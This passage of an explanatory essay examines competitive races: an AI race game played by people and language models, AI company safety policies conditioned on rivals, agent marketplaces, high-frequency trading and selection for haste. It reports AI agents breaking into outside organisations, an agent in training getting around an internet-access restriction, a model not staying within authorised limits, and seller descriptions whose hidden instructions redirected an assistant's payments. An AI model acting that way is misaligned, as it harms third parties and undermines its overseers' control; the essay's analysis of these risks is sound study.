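The effect in the paper's title is the least certain. When both players had just played safe, being one step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among people who had just played unsafe themselves, being behind slightly lowered the estimated odds.

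Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the effect to a fear of falling behind, which would fit *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where those who are behind gamble. A simpler explanation is that only winners risked a setback in the game, so a player who expected to lose could make unsafe moves and collect an extra 1.4 points a round at no risk. In real life, a company that is behind may still cause an accident.

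The experiment also can't show how much of the recklessness came from competition, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group who developed the same technology alone. Fernández Domingos and Han do cite earlier tournament experiments in which people often took more risks when the contest was closer to winner-take-all.

### Language models in the same game

For *Humans Are More Diverse*, published in August 2026, a team that included Fernández Domingos and Han had seven language models play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano had the lowest share of unsafe moves, at 17 percent, followed by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was close to the human average of 56 percent. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

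The language models also reacted differently to risk. The table shows how often five of them played unsafe. The last row gives the prediction of a model in which players imitate successful strategies, including two that copy the opponent's last move.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (after the first round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
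| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Prediction if players strongly imitate success | 99% | 98% | 2% |

Neither people nor these five models switch as sharply as predicted. To match the human results, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume that players respond only weakly to differences in how much strategies earn.

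Claude Opus 5 switched sharply, playing unsafe in almost every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. Its average of 33 percent unsafe decisions across the three risk levels suggests it also played safe at a risk of 60 percent. Two players who chose a fixed strategy together would do the same, because playing unsafe throughout earns them slightly more at a risk of 10 percent and much less at the other two levels. A model facing its own copy can reach this result without agreement, since both copies tend to make the same choice. Against a different model, the same behaviour could leave it with 5 points.

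The team sorted the first five rounds of all games into eleven common patterns. People's games showed all eleven, Claude Opus 5's showed only two, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets 340 different people against repeated runs of the same model, and one person who played 60 times might also look repetitive. But the lack of variety could matter in practice because companies run many copies of one model, and if that model tends to rush, all its copies may rush together.

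Only some models responded to the same things as people. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was how far ahead or behind it was, and the opponent's last move hardly improved the prediction. Two of the Gemini models responded mainly to the level of risk.

### Races with more than two models

The team also ran races with three, four and five players, but only with the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players. However, these games are a weak test of the prediction that more competitors make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players.

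GPT-5-nano's position in the race had a mixed effect on how often it played unsafe. It did so 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading, which is consistent with taking more risks when behind. When the team described the company's executive as fond of risk, the model played unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). This is probably because unsafe moves are faster, so the copies that had already played unsafe most often were in the lead.

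These descriptions of the executive changed play more than anything else in the study. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured taste for risk barely predicted how they played. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the gamble measured a preference that people already had, while the description gave the model a role to play.

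### What such a game can tell us about deployed agents

A model may also choose a move without understanding the race. The team tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent. When the team gave it the correct arithmetic for each move, its unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 percent, although the margins of error overlap. Its unsafe play varied between 0 and about 33 percent when the team changed the cover story for the same game. Larger models probably make fewer mistakes, but the team didn't give them this test. Five of the seven were also small or fast versions rather than their companies' most capable models.

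A prompted game can show how a particular model responds to a particular description of a race, how easily a change of wording alters that response, and whether copies of the model behave alike. This is useful to know before giving an agent a competitive task, because the company that deploys it will write instructions much like the description of the executive.

The game can't show how often the same model would cut corners at work. The points are worth nothing to a model, and the game labels one of the two buttons "unsafe". A model that has learned to avoid that word may look careful in the game and still skip a check in a long programming task, where nothing is labelled. No option was labelled "unsafe" for OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But a model that treats the game as harmless fiction may play recklessly and still be careful with real systems.

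### Company policies that depend on rivals

Some AI companies' safety policies depend partly on what their competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards required for its most dangerous models. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it may adjust these requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism.

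The clause resembles the strategy of starting safe and then copying a rival, though it limits how far the copying may go. But the promise about overall risk becomes easier to keep once a rival has released something dangerous, because a second dangerous system may add little to the existing risk. The threat to respond could in principle discourage a rival from cutting corners, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. This works only if the rival would mind the response, and a rival that expects to win anyway may not.

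OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements, still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. But Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, so the clause may change.

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Similarly, in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, only a team with a large lead can take every precaution and still win. Leads in AI have mostly been short, so the condition for a pause may rarely hold.

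### Companies that paused anyway

Yet both companies held back some of their work within months. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that was preparing its latest models for release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026).

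Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside groups and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. Eight days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

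These decisions delayed the companies in a close race, so competition evidently doesn't force a company to continue regardless of circumstances. The race still went on, and new flagship models came out in November.

### Would they have acted differently without rivals?

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic has been hasty, because nobody has observed either company without rivals. A two-week pause could still be hasty if the company would have paused for six months without competitors. If a company weakens a policy, it might have done so even without competitors, perhaps because it decided that the old rule was unworkable or the danger smaller.

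The policies are the more direct evidence of competitive pressure, because in them companies name rivals as a reason to do less for safety. But a written condition doesn't show that a company has ever acted on it. Competition can also influence a policy when profit isn't the motive. A company that cares only about safety might refuse to pause alone if it believed a less careful rival would take its place.

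The pauses have other explanations too. Each followed a failure in the company's own systems, and a company without rivals would also want to repair a model that attacks outsiders. Lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers are also reasons to stop that have little to do with winning. The timing may have helped, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both dealing with break-ins in August, so each could slow down while its main rival did the same.

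Both kinds of evidence also come mostly from what companies choose to announce. Announcing a pause makes a company look responsible, but the public may never learn about a test it skipped to meet a launch date. Hill and Stein could measure haste in science because an independent archive graded thousands of protein structures and some laboratories cared less than others about being first. A similar study of AI companies would need records of how long each model was tested and which problems appeared after its release. Researchers could then check whether the same company tests for less time when a rival is about to launch.

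## Races among automated agents in markets

In the AI race game, researchers told the language models that they were competing and labelled the risky button. Software that buys and sells can end up in a race without being told about it, because of how a customer or an exchange chooses between offers. Trading programs have competed on speed on stock exchanges for years. Language models are only starting to work as shopping and sales agents, but an early experiment suggests that they may create a similar race.

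### Buyers that take the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which language models act for both sides. An assistant agent represents each customer, and a service agent represents each business, which is either a Mexican restaurant or a building contractor. The assistant searches a catalogue, writes to businesses, receives proposals and pays for one of them. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

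A customer's gain from a purchase is

gain = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the business provides everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. The value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $10 on average, a customer who gets it for $9 gains $11. If she asked for live music and the restaurant has none, she loses the $9. It therefore pays to compare offers before buying.

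Bansal and colleagues tested separately whether a business benefits from appearing first in the search results and whether it benefits from replying first. For the search results, they changed only the order of three identical businesses. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The order of replies mattered far more. A blog post about the project, Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, gives these shares.

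| Model acting for the customer | Chose first proposal | Chose second | Chose third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13% | 7% |

The two effects ran in opposite directions in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. It chose the business listed last in the search results 57 percent of the time for restaurants and 67 percent for contractors, but in the table it always accepted the first proposal.

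Bansal and colleagues report that replying first gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though the smallest they found was 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 chose contractors. These ratios are rough. The percentages in the table are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each row is based on only about 15 purchases. The ratio also can't be calculated when the third proposal never wins.

It is also unclear how much this habit harms customers. If the proposals were as alike as the businesses in the search test, a customer lost nothing by accepting the first one. The test doesn't show how much worse an early offer could be before a model turned it down.

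Another experiment by Bansal and colleagues suggests that haste can greatly reduce customers' gains. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that assistants wrote to more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early proposals from them. But some models may have chosen badly because the list was long, so haste may not explain the whole decline.

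For the sellers, this comes close to a winner-take-all race to reply. Microsoft warns that businesses may start to compete on response speed instead of quality. In the experiment, buyers rewarded speed, but sellers couldn't respond by lowering quality because they never learned from the sales they lost. A real seller might reply sooner by skipping a stock check or using a smaller model, and such sellers might then become more common, but the experiment didn't show this.

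### Whether newer models still do this

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 language models on 3,600 hotel bookings in New York. For each booking, the model saw two or three hotels with their prices, reviews and other details, and chose one. Kireyev then repeated every task with the options in a different order.

Five models, all small and open-weight, chose the earlier option 88 to 100 percent of the time, whatever the hotels were like. The other 23 models' choices depended on the hotels, though some still leaned towards one position. Most of the Qwen3 models, for instance, tended to choose the later option, as Qwen3-4B did in the search test. More capable models generally made more consistent choices.

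*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how marketing affects AI shoppers, still found a strong bias towards options listed first. In PriceBench, however, this bias was severe only in weak models.

Neither result shows whether newer models still accept the first reply. In PriceBench, the hotels appear side by side, so a model can't book one before it has seen the others. A model that compares two offers well when it has both may still accept the first if they arrive ten seconds apart. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the reply-order test with the leading models of 2026.

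### How an old price creates a race

High-frequency trading has a much longer record. Its programs buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second, and many of their races begin with a stale quote, an offer made before the latest news.

Suppose a dealer offers to sell 1,000 shares of an American stock index fund for $100.01 each. The price of a related contract then jumps in Chicago, and each share of the fund is now worth $100.11. Until the dealer cancels the old offer, anyone who accepts it gains 10 cents a share, or $100 in total. Other firms' programs race to buy the shares before the dealer's program can cancel the offer.

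A firm can win without secret information. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so one firm will be first even if everybody sees the news at the same moment. If ten equally fast firms take part, including the dealer, the dealer cancels in time in only one race out of ten on average. It loses $100 in each of the other nine, an average loss of $90 per race. Each of the nine other firms expects to make $10 per race, but one that became reliably faster than the rest would make $100 every time. Every firm therefore has a strong reason to buy faster equipment.

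The dealer recovers its losses by widening the gap between the prices at which it buys and sells. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that the design of the exchanges causes the problem. They estimate that the race over one pair of products, a contract on the S&P 500 index and a fund that follows it, was worth about $75 million a year.

### What trading races cost

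For a long time nobody could measure these races properly, because ordinary market records show only successful orders. In those records, a race in which five programs tried to buy looks the same as a single purchase. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) solved this by using records of every message to and from the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. The data cover about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015.

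An average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by only 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 percent of races, the winning message had reached the exchange slightly later than a losing one, because small random delays inside the exchange's computers changed the order.

The average race was worth only about £2, but races accounted for about 22 percent of trading in these shares. Six firms had 82 percent of the wins and, because they took part so often, 87 percent of the losses.

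Race profits came to about 53 cents for every $10,000 of trading outside the races, while trading cost investors just over $3 per $10,000. Without the races, dealers could charge less, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that trading costs would fall by 17 percent. They estimate the sums at stake in stock markets worldwide at about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from nine weeks of trading in London, so it is much less certain than the count of races.

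Most of these programs follow fixed rules, such as buying one product when a related price jumps, so they don't make more mistakes under pressure. Their owners spend money on microwave links, undersea cables and space on the roofs of exchanges, and by 2021 there were plans for dedicated satellite links. Arriving five millionths of a second sooner doesn't change an order, so the waste resembles that in Bitcoin mining, where competitors spend more to win a prize that doesn't grow.

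Aquilina and colleagues note that even with these races, electronic trading has lowered costs overall compared with human trading on exchange floors. Stopping the races wouldn't require a return to floor trading.

High-frequency trading is good evidence that automated competitors can keep racing for years over tiny margins, but it offers little evidence about whether they would lower the quality of their work to go faster. Language models might do so, because their answers often improve when they spend longer on them. An AI sales agent that hurries to reply is therefore more like a scientist who could publish now or keep working than like a trading algorithm.

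### Making orders wait for each other

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short time, for example a tenth of a second, and then processes them together. Everyone in a batch who trades does so at the same price, the one at which supply meets demand.

In the earlier example, suppose three firms want the dealer's 1,000 shares, which are now worth $100.11 each, and one firm is five millionths of a second faster than the others. On an ordinary exchange, the fastest firm buys the shares for $100.01 each and makes $100. In a batch auction, all three orders normally arrive before the batch closes, and the shares go to the highest bidder. If the fastest firm bids $100.05, a rival can bid $100.06 and still make a profit. The bidding pushes the price to about $100.11, so the dealer gets a fair price even if it didn't have time to cancel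 its offer.

Speed now matters only if the news breaks so late that the fast firm's order makes it into the batch and the others' orders don't. The chance of this is

speed advantage / length of the batch,

or 5 millionths of a second divided by 100,000 millionths, which is 1 in 20,000. The advantage that used to be worth $100 is now worth about half a cent on average. It would hardly pay for a satellite link.

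| Time between auctions | Chance that the advantage matters | Average value of the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None (orders handled one at a time) | Certain | $100 |
| 1 thousandth of a second | 1 in 200 | 50 cents |
| 10 thousandths | 1 in 2,000 | 5 cents |
| 100 thousandths | 1 in 20,000 | Half a cent |

Budish (2015), in *A Market Design Perspective on the HFT Debate*, suggests batches of 10 or 100 milliseconds, which is a long time for a computer but not for a person. The auction removes the value of tiny speed advantages but not of large ones. A firm 50 milliseconds slower than its rivals would still miss half of the 100-millisecond batches.

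Later theory broadly supports the use of batch auctions. Haas, Khapko and Zoican (2021), in *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions*, find that batch auctions reduce what fast traders earn from their information. Investment in faster trading feeds a race on an ordinary exchange, but they find that faster trading can help investors once auctions are in place, because more firms can then bid for the same stale quote and compete away the profit.

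Several exchanges have proposed short delays, called speed bumps, as a different remedy. As of 2021, Aquilina and colleagues saw no broad agreement among regulators about what to do. The firms that profit from the races also have good reason to defend the existing system.

### Collecting offers in an agent marketplace

An agent marketplace could use the same principle, but it would need much longer batches. Suppose one restaurant's agent answers in two seconds and another's in 20. A batch of a tenth of a second would make no difference. If the customer's assistant waited a minute before choosing, it would have both proposals, and the faster restaurant would have no advantage from answering first. That restaurant's agent could use the remaining 58 seconds to check its stock or work out a better price.

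The cutoff is less of a problem here than on an exchange, where news about share prices can arrive just before a batch closes. The minute starts when the customer makes a request, so every seller gets the full minute. A seller that needs two minutes would still have to hurry, but it would gain nothing by answering in two seconds.

Researchers already run simulated markets of this kind. In *Market-Bench* (2026), language models bid for supplies. The highest bids win and a random draw breaks ties, so replying sooner earns nothing. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) had 11 leading models act as sellers and submit sealed offers to customers who cared about more than price. The models could compete this way, but not very well. Even the best made less than a third of the profit possible with hindsight, and the models that won the most customers were often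 not the ones that made the most money.

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) studies markets in which AI agents submit sealed bids for the right to answer a user's request. Each agent has an incentive to bid less than the job is worth to it, and if the best-suited agent bids too low, a worse one gets the job. In simulations, the resulting losses were often much smaller than the theoretical worst case.

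Choosing between restaurants is harder than choosing between bids for identical shares. A marketplace can't just take the lowest price, because a cheap meal may lack something the customer wanted. Kireyev found that models also weigh quality against price differently. On the same set of bookings, GPT-5.4 chose hotels costing $247 a night on average, while Phi-4 Mini chose hotels costing $393. An assistant choosing for a customer would need that customer's preferences, and the marketplace should probably shuffle the offers so that none benefits from its place in the list.

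Customers in Magentic Marketplace did worse when their assistants had 100 businesses to consider than when they had fewer, so a short list of suitable sellers may work better than inviting offers from everyone.

Waiting also doesn't stop sellers from cheating in other ways. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses fake reviews, invent awards or hide instructions for the customer's assistant in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but the hidden instructions could redirect all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business. If speed no longer wins customers, sellers have more reason to try tricks like these.

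A race between sellers to reply first should be easier to stop than a race between AI companies. A customer's assistant can decide to wait before it pays, and that customer benefits even if no one else's assistant waits, so nobody has to persuade the sellers to slow down together. The delay hardly matters when booking a dinner for next week, but someone with a burst pipe may be right to take the first plumber who answers.

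## Whether selection among AI agents would favour haste or patience

If shopping assistants keep buying from whoever replies first, the fastest sales agents will earn the most. Their owners will probably run more copies of them, and other sellers may switch to the same agents. Hasty agents could then become common even if nobody set out to build them. This would be selection, in which a trait spreads because those that have it survive, grow or multiply more than others.

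A patient competitor sometimes has more reason to hurry than an impatient one, so selection for haste does not necessarily work against patience.

### When patience speeds up a race

Suppose the winner of the earlier patent race gets an income of 1 million dollars a year forever. At a discount rate of r, this income is worth 1/r million dollars today. If r is 0.1, that is 10 million dollars, the same prize as before. It still costs a² million dollars a year to have a success rate of a.

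| Discount rate | Value of the prize today | Success rate of each firm, racing | Success rate of each firm, joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 million | 3.37 a year | 0.66 a year |
| 5 percent | 20 million | 6.68 a year | 0.68 a year |
| 2 percent | 50 million | 16.67 a year | 0.70 a year |

Halving the discount rate almost doubles the speed of the race but hardly changes the speed the firms would choose if they cooperated. A year's delay costs cooperating firms one year's income, however patient they are. A racing firm could lose all the future income to a rival, and that income is worth more to a patient firm.

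The extra speed comes entirely from the higher value of the prize. If the winner instead got a single payment of 10 million dollars, cutting the discount rate from 10 to 5 percent would slow each firm slightly, from 3.37 to 3.35, because a patient firm minds waiting less.

A patient firm also tends to beat an impatient one because patience makes it faster, so selection among such firms would favour patience. If one firm discounts the lasting income at 5 percent and the other at 10 percent, they settle at success rates of about 5.7 and 3.8, and the patient firm wins 60 percent of the time.

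### When patience slows a race down

A shared disaster can reverse this effect. In their model of pacing, Fudenberg and Koh prove that a lower discount rate makes pacing easier to sustain if the hazard rises as firms get further ahead of safety. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.04 for every year that both firms race, and the other numbers match the earlier example. Lasting pacing then requires an effective hazard of at least 0.10 a year.

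| Discount rate | Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.088 a year | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 30 percent | 0.128 a year | Both racing and pacing |
| 25 percent | 0.143 a year | Both racing and pacing |

A firm that discounts at 50 percent cares mostly about the first few years of a race, when the danger is still low, while more patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later years. If the hazard were the same at every distance above the safety threshold, the discount rate would make no difference.

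Patience also makes a firm more willing to stop first when its rival would be slow to notice. In the earlier example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that stop for good, a firm with a discount rate of 30 percent would rather stop first than race forever if its rival would take no more than 2.7 years on average to notice. For a more patient firm, with a discount rate of 25 percent, the limit is 3.2 years.

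Patience has opposite effects in these models because firms give up different things for speed. In the patent race, they spend money on research today, so patience raises the value of the future prize but not the cost of pursuing it. When going faster could cause a shared disaster, firms risk their own future profits, which patience also makes more valuable to them.

Patience may still not slow a race much. In Gan's model, racing companies delay another month only if doing so lowers cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. If they didn't discount the future at all, they would still require a reduction of 7.5 points. Under a common rule, removing discounting would lower the required reduction from 0.25 points to zero.

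### How patient language models are

Researchers have tried to measure the discount rates of language models by asking them to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people. In the usual formula, a payment in t days is worth

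amount / (1 + k·t),

where a higher k means less patience. People in the comparison group had a k of about 0.013, so 100 dollars in 30 days was worth about 72 dollars to them today. The models' values were below 0.005, which makes the same payment worth at least 87 dollars.

But the models' patience was unstable. Reasoning step by step made one small model favour immediate rewards more strongly, but it made a somewhat larger one more patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered 30 models a choice between 20,000 dollars in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the money had to arrive within one to five years, only the smaller sum made sense, because the larger one would come too late. Yet the small model Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options were listed. Only leading models, such as GPT-5.4 and those in the Claude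 family, chose sensibly at least 95 percent of the time.

Results from other tests are similarly mixed. According to *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' willingness to wait didn't change as expected with the size of the reward and the length of the delay. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's choices followed a smooth curve like the one economists use for people, but the main analysis left out models without a consistent curve.

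A model may also answer such questions without having any preference about time. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), one model wrote that it had estimated when a typical person would decide to wait. Models can be wrong about how they reached an answer, but imitating people would explain some of the inconsistency.

An agent that acts for a user should apply the user's discount rate, not its own. *EconEvals* (2025) includes a test of this, in which the prompt gives an interest rate and the model has to choose accordingly. Developers may also be able to adjust a model's patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues raised the odds of a long-term answer from Qwen3-4B about 3.4 times by changing the model's internal activity.

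An agent's patience may therefore be more like a setting than a lasting trait. None of these tests measures haste, since an agent that would wait a month for a larger payment may still hand in a program without testing it.

### The argument that haste would spread

The case for expecting hasty agents to take over has four premises:

- Agents differ in haste, and their copies or successors inherit the difference.
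- Hasty agents win more often, and winners gain copies or resources.
- The costs of haste come later or fall on others.
- No later round corrects the result.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues more broadly that companies will adopt the AI agents that help them beat their rivals and will copy the more successful designs. He expects this to favour agents that deceive people, seek power and have weak constraints. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will do better whenever breaking the law helps it compete.

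Hendrycks is concerned with selfishness in general, but the same reasoning applies to haste. Unlike an agent that must always run a check, an agent that may skip it can choose to run it only when this helps it win.

He also argues that selection could act very quickly, because it depends on the number of generations, and several generations of AI could pass within minutes. Whether selection favours haste also depends on how long it takes to notice mistakes. If companies replace their agents every week according to that week's results, a mistake that takes a month to appear won't count against the agent that made it.

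### How hasty methods could spread in science

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) shows how selection could favour haste even among scientists who never cheat or deliberately cut corners. Labs whose methods lead to many publications train more students, who take those methods with them. The methods can spread this way without anyone responding to competition, whereas Hill and Stein's scientists rush because they fear a rival.

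In the model, 100 labs test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Each lab has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100. In the version described here, every lab recognises a true hypothesis 80 percent of the time. More effort means fewer false positives, which are results that support a false hypothesis, but it also takes time:

chance of starting a study in a given round = 1 − 0.2·log₁₀(e)

chance of a false positive = 0.8 / (1 + 0.2·e).

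Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. These formulas give the following results for three levels of effort.

| Effort | Studies per 100 rounds | Chance of a false positive | Papers per 100 rounds | Share of papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 63 | 5 percent | 8 | 36 percent |
| 15 | 76 | 20 percent | 20 | 69 percent |
| 1 | 100 | 67 percent | 68 | 88 percent |

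At the end of each simulated round, an old lab closes and a new one opens with nearly the same methods as a lab that has published a lot. All labs start with an effort of 75. Over a million rounds, effort falls and wrong results come to dominate the literature.

The least careful lab in the table publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It runs only 1.6 times as many studies, so speed explains only a small part of the difference. The rest comes from false positives, which journals can't tell apart from real discoveries. Selection would similarly favour haste among AI agents whose customers can't tell a finished job from one that only looks finished.

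If journals published all results and valued them equally, the careless lab would have only its 1.6-fold advantage from speed. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* argues that institutions could slow the decline this way, for example by publishing more negative results. Some journals already agree to publish a study before anyone knows its outcome.

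Checking other labs' work is a weaker remedy. Smaldino and McElreath added replications, in which one lab repeats another's study, and set the penalty for a failed replication at 100 times what the original lab had gained from the paper. Effort fell more slowly but still reached a low level, even when half of all studies were replications. Some careless labs escaped detection, including the most successful labs.

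Smaldino and McElreath (2023) later corrected a coding error. In some runs, each lab was supposed to develop its own habit of replicating, but the program did not use it. The error should not affect the runs with a fixed share of replications, and Smaldino and McElreath report that their conclusions still hold.

The evidence from real science fits the model but doesn't prove it. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of research in the social and behavioural sciences, covering studies from 1960 to 2011. On average, these studies had only a 24 percent chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period, despite repeated appeals for larger samples. Scientists may also have kept using small samples because they misunderstood statistics or couldn't afford larger ones.

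### When haste stops paying

The example that follows tests the premise about who bears the costs. Suppose a hasty and a careful type of agent start with equal resources, for example computing power or customers. The winner of each round grows by half, and the hasty type wins 70 percent of the rounds. But in each round it also has a probability q of an accident that destroys half of its resources. (These numbers are illustrative.)

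Over many rounds, the hasty type typically grows by a factor of 1.5^0.7 · 0.5^q per round and the careful type by 1.5^0.3. The two are equal when

q = 0.4 · ln(1.5) / ln(2) ≈ 0.23.

Haste therefore spreads as long as the chance of an accident in each round is below about 23 percent. Above that, the careful type takes over, although it still loses most rounds.

Now suppose each accident also destroys half of the careful type's resources. Both types start with one unit of resources, and the hasty type wins seven of the ten rounds shown in the table.

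| Accidents in ten rounds | Only the hasty type suffers | Both types suffer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hasty 17.1, careful 3.4 | Hasty 17.1, careful 3.4 |
| Two | Hasty 4.3, careful 3.4 | Hasty 4.3, careful 0.8 |
| Five | Hasty 0.5, careful 3.4 | Hasty 0.5, careful 0.1 |

When accidents harm both types equally, the hasty type ends up with 84 percent of the remaining resources, no matter how many accidents happen. After five accidents, both types have less than they started with, but the hasty type has still gained relative to the careful one. Selection depends only on how the types do relative to each other, so it can't protect them from a disaster that harms both equally.

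The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models can anticipate a shared disaster, and may slow down because they would lose their own profits in it. But selection acts only on harm that has already occurred, so it eliminates haste only if that harm fell mainly on those who were hasty.

Haste also has an advantage when accidents come late. If there are no accidents for ten rounds, the hasty type will typically control 84 percent of the resources. One accident would then reduce its share only to 72 percent, and it would take three to bring it below half.

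The limit of 23 percent also assumes that an accident hits the whole type at once, as when every copy of a model has the same fault. If each copy has its own accidents, their good and bad luck averages out, and haste spreads as long as the risk is below about 30 percent. Haste therefore hurts a type more when its copies share the same faults, but only if the damage doesn't spread to everyone else.

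### Who loses when resources run out

A shared resource can favour haste even without accidents, as it does in yeast. Yeast cells can ferment sugar quickly, or respire it more slowly and get far more energy from each unit.

Suppose a fast cell eats 4 units of sugar an hour and needs 10 to produce another cell, while an efficient cell eats 1 unit an hour and needs only 4. The fast type then multiplies at a rate of 0.4 an hour and the efficient type at 0.25. The table shows how many cells of each type there are when 1,000 units of sugar have run out, if there was one of each at the start.

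| How the cells get their sugar | Fast cells | Efficient cells |
|---|---|---|
| They share one flask | 95 | 17 |
| Each type has its own flask with half of the sugar | 51 | 126 |

In a shared flask, fast cells use the sugar that efficient cells save. In separate flasks, the efficient cells' own descendants use it, and there are more cells in total. Which type spreads therefore depends on which cells get the saved sugar, even though neither type has become more patient or careful.

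An old argument in economics holds that if people own their wealth separately, the patient ones will end up with most of it. Suppose two people start with equal savings and earn the same return. Under a standard assumption about how people value spending, each person spends a share of their wealth every year equal to their discount rate. If one discounts at 2 percent and the other at 5 percent, the patient person's wealth grows 3 percentage points faster, and after a century she owns about 95 percent of the total.

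Selection could favour patience among AI agents that kept their own earnings. An agent that reinvested in better tools would eventually control more resources than one whose owner used it for quick income. But this holds only if property is secure. If a rival could take whatever a patient agent had saved, the agent would do better to spend it first.

The argument also concerns saving, not the care someone takes at work. A patient saver could become rich by selling careless work if customers never found out. Selection could then favour both patience with money and haste at work, even in the same agent.

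### The fastest speed that can last

Even a race for unclaimed resources doesn't necessarily reward the hastiest competitor. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models civilisations that spread from star to star by launching small probes called seeds. Whoever lands first keeps the new star's resources. Over many generations, those who expand fastest dominate the frontier, whatever the first colonists wanted.

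But they still have to wait at each star. Suppose only one seed in 1,000 survives the journey, and a new colony can build one seed at first, with that number doubling every 20 years.

| Time before launch | Seeds launched | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 180 years | 512 | 0.5 |
| 200 years | 1,024 | 1.0 |
| 220 years | 2,048 | 2.0 |

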